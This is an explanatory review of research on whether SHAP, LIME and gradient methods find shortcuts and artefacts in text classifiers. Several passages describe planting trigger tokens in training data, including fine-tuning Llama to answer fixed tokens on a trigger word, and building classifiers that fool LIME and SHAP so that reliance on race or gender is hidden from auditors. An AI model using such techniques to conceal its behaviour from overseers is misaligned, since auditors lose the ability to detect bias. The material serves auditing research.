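Bastings and colleagues used three collections of English texts with two labels each: single sentences from film reviews, longer film reviews of about 200 tokens, and Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic. They made up tokens that occur nowhere in these texts, so that no existing text could contradict the rule, and tested three kinds of shortcut:

| Shortcut | Rule |
|---|---|
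| Single token | "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1 |
| Token in context | "#0" and "#1" have these meanings only if a third made-up token is also in the text |
| Ordered pair | Both tokens are in the text, and the one that comes first gives the label |

The second and third rules stand in for cues such as "3 out of 10", whose parts mean little on their own.

To make an artificial example, the team took a random text, inserted the tokens for a randomly chosen label at random positions, and replaced the text's original label with the new one. A positive review could thus be labelled negative. They added enough of these examples to make each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token rules, they also put one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that the token alone would not indicate the label. They then trained one model on the enlarged data and another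 of the same design on the original data.

The next two checks used a test set in which every text contains the shortcut. The models with the planted shortcut were right at least 99.7% of the time, which shows that they had learned the rule. The others were right 50% of the time, no better than chance, which shows that nothing else in these texts predicts the label. On ordinary test texts, the shortcut lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on average, so a developer who looked only at the usual test score would not have noticed it.

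The team scored each explanation method by precision at k. They took the k tokens with the highest attributions, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut, and calculated the share that belonged to the shortcut. With a single-token shortcut, the score is the share of texts in which that token ranks first. With a two-token shortcut, a method that always finds one token and never the other scores 0.5.

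In many of the artificial texts, the shortcut's label matches the original label, so the model might also use the review itself. The team therefore repeated the tests on texts where the two labels conflict and got very similar results.

### The best method depends on the model

They tested BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads a text one token at a time. The table gives the lowest and highest precision across the three collections. The figures for LIME and integrated gradients come from one of the better settings for each model.

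| Model and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.70–0.99 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.47–0.71 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| LSTM, gradient L2 norm | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |
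| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71–0.88 | 0.71–0.81 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |

On BERT, the simple gradient norm found almost every shortcut. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan's team designed to fix a known weakness of plain gradients, did much worse. On the LSTM, the gradient norm typically found one token of a pair and missed the other, while gradient times input, the worst method on BERT, was the best at finding ordered pairs. Bastings and colleagues suspect that gradients are less noisy in BERT because it has connections that bypass its layers, but they did not test this.

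A method could score well on an easy shortcut and poorly on a harder one. LIME found the single token in every toxic-comment text that contained it, but its precision fell to 0.59 for the token in context, where one token matters only in combination with another. On average, a reader would have had to go 77 tokens down LIME's ranking to find both. Someone who looked only at the top of the list would probably notice one odd token without learning that it depends on a second.

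Settings mattered about as much as the choice of method. For BERT, computing the gradient score by averaging a token's rates of change instead of taking their norm makes positive and negative rates cancel out, and precision drops from nearly 1 to between 0.34 and 0.46. No baseline for integrated gradients was best everywhere. On the single-token shortcut, padding tokens gave a precision of 0.79 for sentences but 0.28 for longer reviews, while the mask placeholder gave 0.71 and 0.99. LIME was much better with 1,000 variants of each text than with 100, and only a little better again with 3,000.

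LIME's results also depended on which token replaced the deleted words. For the token in context in single sentences, its precision on BERT was 0.88 when Bastings and colleagues used BERT's "unknown word" token and 0.62 when they used the mask token. They suggest that BERT handles the mask token less well because the token does not appear during fine-tuning. SHAP's text tools use the mask token by default, so they may have the same problem, but the team did not test SHAP. Their models are also old and small by current standards, and each result comes from a single training run.

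Made-up tokens such as "#0" are also easier to notice than most real artefacts. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted actors' names in film reviews, one only in favourable reviews and another only in unfavourable ones, and trained GPT-2 on them. The planted names were in 0.3% of the training reviews, but putting the "bad" actor into favourable test reviews cut accuracy on those reviews from 84% to 54%, and putting the "good" actor into unfavourable ones cut it from 70% to 33%. With the names in 1% of the training reviews, the model got nearly all such test reviews wrong.

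The team then compared the attributions of planted names with those of random names in the same reviews. LIME separated the two groups better than integrated gradients did, as did a new method that traces the output back through the attention heads that most influence the label. This study did not include SHAP either.

### Planted words and SHAP

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, did test SHAP, on a model about ten times the size of BERT. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small chat model, to answer with one fixed token whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. They then measured what share of the attribution fell on the trigger word:

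| Method | Share on the trigger word |
|---|---|
| Removing one word at a time | 1.000 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.040 |

Shapley value sampling, which adds features in random orders and averages their contributions, estimates the same quantity as KernelSHAP. Both explained the same model with the same background, so most of the gap between 0.669 and 0.135 presumably comes from estimation error. Using too few masked prompts is a likelier cause of KernelSHAP's poor result than the one Lee and colleagues give, which is that it fits a linear model to something non-linear. That fit gives exact Shapley values for any model if it uses every set of features.

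The study's tests on tables of numbers support this. In one of them, the model has ten true/false inputs and outputs "true" only if all are true. The mean squared error was 0.355 for KernelSHAP and 0.010 for Shapley value sampling. Ten inputs have only 1,024 subsets, so KernelSHAP could have used them all and had no sampling error. It therefore makes sense to increase the number of samples until the KernelSHAP scores stop changing before drawing conclusions from them.

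The team also tested a version of Llama that followed the trigger rule less reliably. No method put more than 8% of the attribution on the trigger word for that model, but the scores could be low because the model relied less on the word as much as because the methods failed to detect it. Bastings's team had avoided this ambiguity by requiring nearly perfect accuracy on the shortcut texts before scoring any explanation.

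Removing one word at a time got a perfect score because the rule depended on a single word. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) points out that this method fails when either of two words is enough. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.1 without the two words and 0.9 with either or both. If both are present, removing one doesn't change the probability, so the method assigns each word an importance of zero. SHAP assigns each 0.4. Real artefacts are often redundant in this way. For example, an article can contain its publisher's name in several places.

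Delaunay tested KernelSHAP on open models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters that return probabilities for a fixed list of options. When either of two trigger words was enough, SHAP scores for pairs of words correctly showed this 89 to 100% of the time if they explained log-odds, and 57 to 82% if they explained probabilities. A second trigger word can hardly raise a probability that is already close to 1, but it can still raise the log-odds. Explaining one text with 512 masked versions took 1.3 to 3.2 seconds, so there is little reason to use a small sample for models like these.

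Attributions are worse at detecting missing cues than present ones. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) made pairs of sentences with a known difference, either by adding a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence or by deleting a sentence's only sentiment word. They then checked whether attributions could pick out which of GPT-2's internal features (patterns of activity that a second network had separated) had changed. On a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1, attributions scored 0.79 for additions and 0.52 for deletions.

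These results are about internal features, so they may not apply to words, but they resemble the problem of the missing agency tag in fake articles.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also warn against treating agreement between methods as confirmation. For a small neural classifier that took these internal features as input, the importance rankings from SHAP and two gradient methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but SHAP's ranking correlated at only 0.28 with the measured effects of changing the features. This comparison is a little unfair to SHAP because the attributions explained the small classifier, while the researchers measured the effects of their changes on GPT-2's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful".

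### Which words predict the label and which words the model uses

A planted cue is a fair test only if the model needs it. If the rest of the text also predicts the label, a model may ignore the cue, and a method that gives the cue a low score could be right. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, prevented this by giving 12,000 beer reviews random labels. They then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews with a positive label and to "a" in those with a negative label. Nothing else in the reviews could predict the label, so their network, which was right more than 97% of the time, must have been using the articles.

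The team looked at the network's attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to its summary of the review. People often read these weights as explanations. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, hardly more than an even spread would have given them.

In a harder version, the articles in one half of each review predicted the label, and those in the other half were all "a" or all "the" at random. When the informative articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% of the attention on average over 11 training runs, while the uninformative ones in the first half received about 12.6%. Someone using attention to find the cue would have been as likely to pick the wrong half as the right one.

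The team also tested rationale models, which first select some of the words and then classify the text from those words alone. These models selected the articles almost perfectly in the first test. In the second, they sometimes selected uninformative articles and left out informative ones, even though the classifier is designed to read only the selected words.

Zhou and colleagues tested SHAP only on pictures, where it was the best of five methods but put just 69% of its attribution on the altered areas, which covered 40% of the picture on average. Before any real audit, they recommend training a model that has to use a known feature and checking whether the chosen explanation method finds it. Because the rankings in Bastings's study changed so much from one model to another, this check should use the same type of model as the audit and a cue like the one the auditor suspects.

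Wilming, Dox and colleagues (2026), in *GECOBench*, used ordinary gendered words, such as "she" and "aunt", as the known answer. They took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of popular books and wrote a male, a female and a non-binary version of each, changing only those words. BERT's task was to tell the three versions apart. Because the rest of each sentence stays the same, only the gendered words predict the label. The team scored each explanation by the share of its attribution that fell on them.

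Integrated gradients did consistently well on BERT, unlike in the trigger-word test on Llama. LIME and Gradient SHAP, which approximates SHAP values using gradients, were also among the best. But the scores were low overall. When the researchers changed only the words that referred to a sentence's subject, most methods put less than a quarter of their attribution on the altered words.

The team compared versions of BERT with different amounts of the network retrained. All of them were at least 98.7% accurate on the sentences with every gendered word changed. The explanations scored higher when the token embeddings had been retrained or fine-tuned, and those for a one-layer network with no pretraining scored higher still. Wilming and colleagues conclude that BERT picked up gender bias in pretraining and that this bias distorts the explanations. For instance, a model that associates kitchens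 with women might use the word "kitchen" even though it is equally common in all three versions of the text.

If so, however, an explanation that highlights "kitchen" would be faithful to the model, but the benchmark would count it as wrong. A low score could mean that the method is misleading or that it has correctly exposed a biased model, and the researchers acknowledge that developers could not tell which. Bastings's team, by contrast, first confirmed that the model relied on the cue.

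It is also uncertain whether gender bias lowered the scores. The version of BERT with fine-tuned embeddings and attention layers scored lower than the version in which only the embeddings and final layer had changed. If leftover bias were the whole explanation, more retraining should have helped. Swapping words such as "kitchen" for neutral ones would directly test whether BERT's predictions depend on them.

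### SHAP against a model that anyone can read

With a transparent model, researchers can compare attributions with the model's weights without planting an artefact. Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers (2023), in *Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text*, did this with a corpus known to have a strong artefact. The corpus, NELA-GT-2019, contains 1.12 million news articles from 260 sources, and every article has the reliability rating of the site that published it.

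They trained a logistic regression on words and short phrases and fine-tuned DistilBERT on the same articles. They did this once with a random split and once with a source-disjoint split:

| Model | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, source-disjoint split |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 83.75% | 74.48% |
| DistilBERT | 91.3% | 75.4% |

On unfamiliar sites, DistilBERT lost 16 percentage points and nearly all of its advantage over the simpler model. The remaining gap of about one point could easily be chance with 6,000 test articles. Bašić and colleagues infer that both models learned to recognise sources and that DistilBERT did so more. This fits the earlier results of Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues on similar data. However, those results varied widely between source-disjoint splits, and Bašić's team tried only one split.

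Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024) argue in *Yesterday's News* that models learn to recognise publishers when a corpus contains only a few. On their larger benchmark, generalising to different classes of publisher was especially hard, while generalising to articles from other years was easier than they had expected. Their model also did worse on publishers with fewer articles.

Bašić and colleagues then listed the 50 most important features of the logistic regression trained on the random split, first by the size of their weights and then by global SHAP importance. Only 18 features were on both lists. Nearly all the outlet names among the 50 largest weights were missing from the SHAP list, including "ap" (7th by weight), "natural news" (9th), "cnsnews" (23rd), "breitbart" (30th) and "cnn" (43rd). The one that remained, the Russian agency "tass", was 3rd by weight but 30th by SHAP. The SHAP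 list instead had many function words, such as "in", "was" and "the", the last of which ranked 6,557th by weight.

They conclude that SHAP misses the source bias the model has learned, highlights irrelevant words instead, and may be unsuitable for text.

### Why the outlet names dropped out

In a linear model, a feature's global SHAP importance is its weight times its spread. So when features differ in spread, the SHAP ranking can differ from a ranking by weight alone, even if every SHAP value is exactly right. This assumes that Bašić and colleagues used SHAP's standard calculation for linear models, which seems likely.

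Outlet names and function words differ enormously in spread. Most articles don't mention Breitbart at all, but nearly all contain "the", in varying amounts. The classifier's input for each word is a TF-IDF value, which rises with the word's frequency in the article and falls with the number of articles that contain the word. Suppose an outlet's name appears in 1% of articles, with a value of 0.1 where it appears, and the value of "the" typically lies 0.06 above or below its average. These numbers are made up, but they are plausible for such data:

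| Feature | Weight | Spread (average distance from mean) | Global importance | Typical score in an article that names the outlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet name | 5.0 | 0.00198 | 0.0099 | +0.495 |
| "the" | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.0120 | ±0.012 |

The word "the" ranks above the outlet's name in global importance, although its weight is 25 times smaller. In an article that names the outlet, the name contributes about 40 times as much as "the". SHAP would have put the name near the top of that article's explanation, but averaging over the whole corpus hides it. Rare cues like these can do real damage, as the actors' names did in GPT-2.

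Bašić and colleagues are right that a chart of global SHAP importance can miss source names, but their comparison does not show that SHAP misses the names in individual articles. To test that, they could have explained the articles that contain "breitbart" or "natural news" and checked where those names rank. When SHAP values are calculated exactly for a linear model, the ranking follows from the formula, so testing SHAP on a linear model cannot show whether it is faithful to DistilBERT. Xie and Al-Moubayed found that SHAP, integrated gradients and a version of gradient times input all gave identical scores on their linear classifier, so they added a small neural network to compare the methods.

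Weights are also an imperfect standard for this purpose. A phrase can have a large weight and still affect hardly any articles. Also, not every outlet name is a source tag, since a site may mention CNN to criticize its coverage.

The SHAP list also contains likely artefacts that Bašić and colleagues do not discuss. Of the 18 features on both lists, "apos" ranks highest under both methods. It is probably the web code for an apostrophe with its punctuation stripped, so it would reflect how a site's pages were stored. "Read more" looks like a leftover link, and "mr" and "according to" may reflect house style. Even the function words may help identify a source, because publications can differ in how often they use them. Global SHAP importance missed the rare signs of a source in this corpus, but it seems to have found some of the common ones.

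Bašić and colleagues also doubt SHAP because, in several explanations of the logistic regression, the same word was the top reason for "reliable" in one article and for "unreliable" in another. They call this impossible, but it can happen because SHAP compares a word's value in an article with its average value. The word "said" can therefore count towards "reliable" in an article that uses it more than average and towards "unreliable" in one that uses it less. A reversal would be strange only for a rare word that is present in both articles, because its value would be above average in both.

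Their other example comes from DistilBERT. In an article about a figure skater, the word "skating" counts towards "unreliable" in the headline and towards "reliable" in the first sentence. They find it unlikely that the model treats the word so differently in two such similar contexts. They may be right, but the cause could be SHAP's limited number of model calls. In articles of up to 500 tokens, each "skating" may have received an equal share of the score for a chunk that SHAP did not split further. Rerunning the explainer with many more calls would show whether the reversal remains.

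## What theory says an attribution can and cannot establish

Some of the errors in tests with planted shortcuts come from small samples or badly chosen settings. But even an exact SHAP value, with no sampling error, leaves important questions about a model unanswered. Examples with two features are enough to show most of these questions.

### Cues that overlap or work together

When either of two cues is enough to produce the prediction, as with Delaunay's trigger words, SHAP splits the credit between them, even though deleting just one doesn't change the prediction. Suppose an article names its publisher in a tag and again in a footer, and either mention raises the probability of "reliable" from 0.5 to 0.9, but having both raises it no further. Each mention then has a SHAP value of 0.2.

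The model uses the tag in articles without a footer, but an analyst who checks the explanation by deleting the tag might wrongly conclude that the model ignores it.

Two quite different models would give the same pair of scores:

| Model | Neither cue | Tag only | Footer only | Both | SHAP value of each cue | Drop if only the tag goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either cue is enough | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
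| Each cue adds 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Works only with both cues | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The difference matters for fixing the problem, because stripping the tag from incoming articles would remove none of the effect in the first model, half of it in the middle one and all of it in the last.

SHAP interaction values do separate the three models. The score for the pair is the output with both cues, minus the outputs with each cue alone, plus the output with neither. The three models score −0.4, 0 and +0.4. But a text of 300 tokens has 44,850 pairs to score, and a cue such as "3 out of 10" involves more than two tokens.

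Redundancy also makes an artefact harder to see. If the publisher's name appears in eight places and any one of them is enough to raise the model's output by 0.4, each gets an attribution of only 0.05. An analyst who suspects the name can treat all eight as a single feature, which then gets the full 0.4.

Scores for single tokens don't show whether word order matters, either. In one shortcut that Bastings's team planted, the label depended on which of two made-up tokens came first. Suppose the right order raises the output from 0.5 to 0.9 and either token alone leaves it at 0.5. Each token gets 0.2, as in the table, and the explanation doesn't show that swapping them would change the label.

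*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024) proves that a single-layer transformer, a simplified version of networks like BERT, cannot compute its output by adding up a fixed score for each token, except in trivial cases. An attention layer averages over tokens, so repeating a word can leave the average unchanged, whereas a sum of fixed scores would change with each repetition. SHAP can still divide the output for one text among its words, but each word's score applies only to that text.

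Using a transparent model to stand in for a complex one also calls for caution. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) points out that a feature's SHAP value never depends on the other features' values in a linear model, but can in a tree model. A logistic regression and an XGBoost model can therefore make the same predictions on held-out data but have different attributions.

### Features that always occur together

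SHAP values also depend on how the analyst fills in absent features. Lundberg and Lee's original method takes the remaining features into account (the conditional, or observational, definition), while their practical shortcut ignores them (the interventional, or marginal, definition).

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a two-feature example to show how much this matters. In terms of news articles, suppose half the articles in a corpus have both an agency tag and a dateline, and the other half have neither. A model outputs 1 if the tag is there and 0 if it is not, and never looks at the dateline. For an article with both, the averages are:

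| Features that SHAP keeps | Conditional output | Interventional output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tag only | 1 | 1 |
| Dateline only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **SHAP value of the tag** | **0.25** | **0.5** |
| **SHAP value of the dateline** | **0.25** | **0** |

The definitions differ only when SHAP keeps the dateline and drops the tag. In this corpus, an article with a dateline always has a tag, so the conditional average is 1. The interventional average is 0.5 because it pairs the dateline with a tag half the time. The conditional definition therefore gives the dateline half the credit, although the model ignores it.

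Janzing and colleagues argue on causal grounds that the interventional definition is correct, not just a convenient approximation. Tags and datelines may have a common cause, such as an agency's house style, but the inputs alone cause the model's output, and someone can change one input while leaving the others as they are. They conclude that to find out what an input does, you should set its value without using it to infer the others.

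Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including Lundberg and Lee, reply in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice depends on the purpose. They recommend interventional values for explaining a particular model and conditional values for learning about the world that produced the data.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the first purpose with a logistic regression that predicts whether borrowers will default. They replaced each applicant's features with average values, starting with the feature with the highest SHAP value. The predicted risk fell much faster when interventional SHAP values set the order. It had to, because in a linear model a feature's interventional SHAP value is exactly how much the log-odds fall when the average replaces that feature. They note that this holds even when the features are correlated.

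For the second purpose, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a linear model that tends to put its weight on one gene from a correlated group. Conditional values ranked more of the 40 genes near the top than interventional values did, because they shared credit within each group. Interventional values worked about as well with a different linear model that spreads its weight over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while calculating the conditional values took six hours.

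The disagreement has continued. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports that the interventional view is now dominant and that the most common software uses it. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional values, warns that interventional values can mislead when features depend strongly on one another. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the usual objection is that interventional SHAP tests the model on feature combinations that never occur, which can produce implausibly large scores.

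The interventional definition is much better than the conditional one for finding out whether a detector uses an artefact. Conditional values depend only on the model's outputs for inputs that occur in the data. A second model that used the dateline and ignored the tag would give the same output as the first on every article in the example, so both cues would again get conditional values of 0.25. On a new corpus with datelines but no tags, the two models would give opposite outputs. Interventional values distinguish the models because they are computed from combinations of cues that the training corpus lacks.

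An attribution of zero for the dateline still doesn't make it safe. A model retrained without the tag may well rely on the dateline instead, as Ribeiro's newsgroup classifier went from using headers to using the names of posters.

Conditional values could help with a different problem: finding stand-ins for something the model never sees. Chen and colleagues trained a model of mortality on age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index. Body mass index still received conditional credit because it correlates with those features. Similarly, an auditor could compute a conditional score for an article's publisher, even if the detector reads only the text. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that simply checking correlations would also work.

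A feature can also have a high interventional score without being a cue to the label. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) discusses suppressor variables, which have no statistical link to the label but help a model correct another feature. Suppose a detector counts typing errors and subtracts 0.01 per word because longer texts contain more errors. In a corpus with an average length of 700 words, a text of 1,200 words gets −5 for its length. The model uses length, but length may have the same distribution in both classes. It is therefore worth counting a suspected cue in each class before calling it an artefact.

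### Rankings that change with retraining

When features are nearly interchangeable, which one a model uses can depend on chance. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of such features can be faithful (match the model), stable (stay the same after retraining) and complete (put every pair in order) at the same time.

The proof uses two features that carry nearly the same information. One training run can produce a model that relies more on the first, and another run can produce an equally good model that relies more on the second. A faithful ranking has to put the first feature higher for one model and the second higher for the other, so it can't be stable, which would require the same order for both models. The only way to avoid this conflict is to rank the features as tied, but then the ranking is not complete. Caraker and colleagues checked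 the proof in the programming language Lean.

The SHAP importance ranking of two interchangeable features can flip in half of all retraining runs. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had some unstable rankings. Conditional SHAP does not solve this instability when the features have equal effects. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the SHAP importances of at least 25 models trained with different random seeds, and reporting a tie when the difference is too small to trust.

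This applies to the comparison between detectors trained on PAN and COLING. Many of their style measures overlap, so some of the differences between the two SHAP rankings could also appear between two detectors trained on the same corpus. Averaging over many detectors trained on each corpus would show which differences come from the corpora, but an auditor of a deployed product would still need that product's own attributions to see what it relies on.

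### Texts that no one would write

SHAP and LIME score words by running the model on texts with many words missing, which are unlike the usual training data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) explains why this is a problem even though the model's responses to the missing words are real.

Their example is a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. Masking the only word in the input leaves just the placeholder, so the word's score is the output for the word minus the output for the placeholder. The training data never contained a placeholder by itself, so the model's output for one depends largely on its starting weights and training settings. Suppose the model gives "decent" a 0.6 probability of being positive. If the placeholder gets 0.3, the word scores +0.3.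 If another random seed gives the placeholder 0.7, the word scores −0.1, even though the output for "decent" is still 0.6.

People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. Hase and colleagues call explanations "socially misaligned" when they reflect something else, such as the effect of a random seed.

They compared five ways of removing tokens. For each, they removed 20%, 50% or 80% of each text at random and measured how much accuracy fell, using ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models on each of two datasets, one of them SNLI. The two best methods were replacing tokens with the mask placeholder, which is SHAP's default for such models, and stopping the network from attending to the removed tokens. Replacing a token's embedding with zeros was up to 10 percentage points worse.

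Filling the gaps with likely words from a language model often gave accuracy more than 10 points below the best method, which is surprising because this method produces the most natural text. But accuracy is only a rough measure of naturalness, because a fluent replacement can also lower accuracy by introducing false evidence, as when "awful" becomes "lovely".

Their remedy is to include texts with gaps in the training data. For each training text, they added a copy with the same label that kept between 5% and 50% of the tokens. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, but raised accuracy on texts with gaps by up to 22.9 points. It is a good option for developers who plan from the start to use explanations. An outside auditor can't use it, because retraining produces a different model from the one under audit.

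*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) proposes a correction that needs less computation and leaves the original model unchanged. It trains a simple linear layer on the model's outputs to counteract the distortion that masking causes. In one example, masking irrelevant areas of a medical image changes the prediction to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. A text detector could fail in the same way if masking ordinary words made it classify everything as "human".

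### A score of zero for a feature in use

*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that it can be wrong to treat a feature as harmless even when its SHAP value is exactly zero on every real input. Researchers often treat features as harmless when their global importance is merely low.

A version of the news example shows how. Tags and datelines again occur together or not at all, but the model now gives these probabilities of "reliable":

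| | No dateline | Dateline |
|---|---|---|
| No tag | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Tag | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The tag adds 0.2 when there is no dateline and subtracts 0.2 when there is one. Interventional SHAP gives these two effects equal weight, so they cancel and the tag's attribution is zero in every article in the corpus. Yet removing the tag from an article that has both cues would raise the model's output from 0.8 to 1.0.

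Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a simple way to prevent this, which is to shuffle each column of the feature table separately before computing SHAP values. Tags and datelines are then no longer correlated, and in the example the tag's average absolute SHAP value rises from zero to 0.05. They prove that if a feature's importance is close to zero after shuffling, the feature can be removed with little effect on the model. The guarantee also holds for KernelSHAP, however poorly it approximates the exact values.

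Shuffling deliberately creates unnatural inputs, which seems reasonable in a search for artefacts because cues that always occur together in one corpus may occur separately in another, where a classifier's hidden dependence on one of them causes errors. The method suits tables of style features better than raw text, where shuffling words between articles would produce nonsense.

Someone can also deliberately hide a feature's influence. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that decided real cases by race or gender but whose explanations mostly highlighted harmless features. This works because explanation methods test a model on artificial inputs, which the model can treat differently from real ones. The researchers used data on criminal defendants, local crime rates and loan applicants. SHAP was harder to fool than LIME, and the disguised classifiers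 did not always make the same decisions as the original biased ones.

*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that grouping a continuous feature's values into ranges can lower its SHAP ranking, and that a vendor could choose the ranges to make the feature look less important.

Dataset artefacts are usually accidents, so researchers checking their own detector have little reason to fear sabotage. But when a school or publisher buys a detector, reassuring SHAP charts from the seller do not prove that the product ignores formatting or a writer's dialect.

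### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general result. They asked whether an attribution can tell you how a model's output would change if one feature of an input changed a little. Their theorems cover every attribution method with two properties:

- A complete method has what Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy, with the average output on the background as the baseline.
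- A linear method treats features separately when the model does. If the model just adds up one function per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. A detector that uses only the number of paragraphs is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose an essay has five paragraphs, and the background essays all have either one or twelve. Here are two possible detectors:

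| Detector | Output at 4 paragraphs | At 5 | At 6 | Average on the background | Attribution at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 |

Adding a paragraph to this essay changes the output of detector B, which has an attribution of zero, but not that of detector A, which has an attribution of 0.4. With only one feature, completeness fixes the attribution at 0.6 minus the background average. The attribution therefore depends on the detector's output for essays of one or twelve paragraphs, not on the slope around five.

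The theorems extend this to models with many features under two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and some of the background lies outside the range of changes being considered. Second, the model could be any of a rich set of functions, which can take any shape near the input and follow straight lines elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough to meet the second assumption.

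Under these assumptions, for any local behaviour and any attribution, some model has both. Therefore, no rule for reading attributions can reliably distinguish two local behaviours, such as responding to a feature and not responding to it. Any such rule's worst-case sensitivity (its chance of recognising a model that responds) and worst-case specificity (its chance of clearing one that doesn't) add up to at most 1, the same total as for a coin toss.

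These are worst cases over all the models that the assumptions allow, so SHAP could still do better than random guessing on some detectors. Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average cases. For a family of simple curves with one random coefficient, the sign of the attribution was wrong about the direction of the slope at least a quarter of the time.

They then tested networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simple gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. The test favoured local methods because it concerned small changes to one feature, usually up to 10% of its range, and the features in the images were single pixels. None of the datasets contained text.

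An analyst looking for artefacts in text usually wants to know what happens when a tag is removed, not when it changes slightly. The theorem does not directly cover features that are only present or absent, although Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to discrete features with more than a few values. If a detector uses only a tag, and SHAP compares the tag's presence with its absence, the tag's SHAP value is exactly the effect of removing it.

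With two or more cues, though, even the direction can be wrong. Suppose the output is 0.5 with neither cue, 0.9 with either one alone and 0.8 with both. Each cue gets an attribution of (0.4 − 0.1) / 2 = +0.15, but deleting either one raises the output from 0.8 to 0.9.

One response, from *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025), is that completeness is too restrictive a requirement. The paper instead builds attributions from the scores of very simple functions, keeping only linearity. Another response is to ask what else you would need to know about a model for its explanations to be useful.

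Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) take the second approach in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They consider the set of models that could have made the prediction, and call an explanation informative if it narrows this to a less complex set, as measured by how well the set can fit random labels. By this standard, a single SHAP explanation is not informative if the model could be any decision tree, but it is if you already know that the tree is shallow.

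Günther and colleagues conclude that, without such knowledge, a single explanation of a complex model provides no tangible information about the model. This seems too pessimistic as a guide to looking for artefacts. Their theory concerns one explanation of one input and allows every function in the class, while researchers can examine hundreds of explanations of a model produced by ordinary training. Still, anyone who generalises from a highlighted word is relying partly on an assumption about the model. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers should disclose how simple or robust their models are, or show that an explanation holds for a region of similar inputs.

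Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct solution, which is to decide exactly what you want to know and ask the model. To find out whether an output responds to a feature, you can try several values of the feature and see whether the output moves. They assume that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the feature. If you try n random values within a distance δ and look for a change of at least ε, you never raise a false alarm, and your chance of detecting a real response is at least

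1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the bracket equals 0.6, so five queries give a 92% chance. The number of queries needed grows exponentially when several features might matter jointly. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a chance of over 90% requires roughly 20,000 queries.

Cues that are either present or absent are easier to test. Testing one suspected tag takes two queries per article, one with the tag and one without, and testing every combination of ten suspected cues takes 1,024. Testing every combination of words in a full-length article is impossible, so an analyst who doesn't suspect a specific cue needs some way to choose what to test. Attributions can help with that choice even when they are too unreliable to establish whether the classifier relies on a cue.

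## Whether people find artefacts they were not told about

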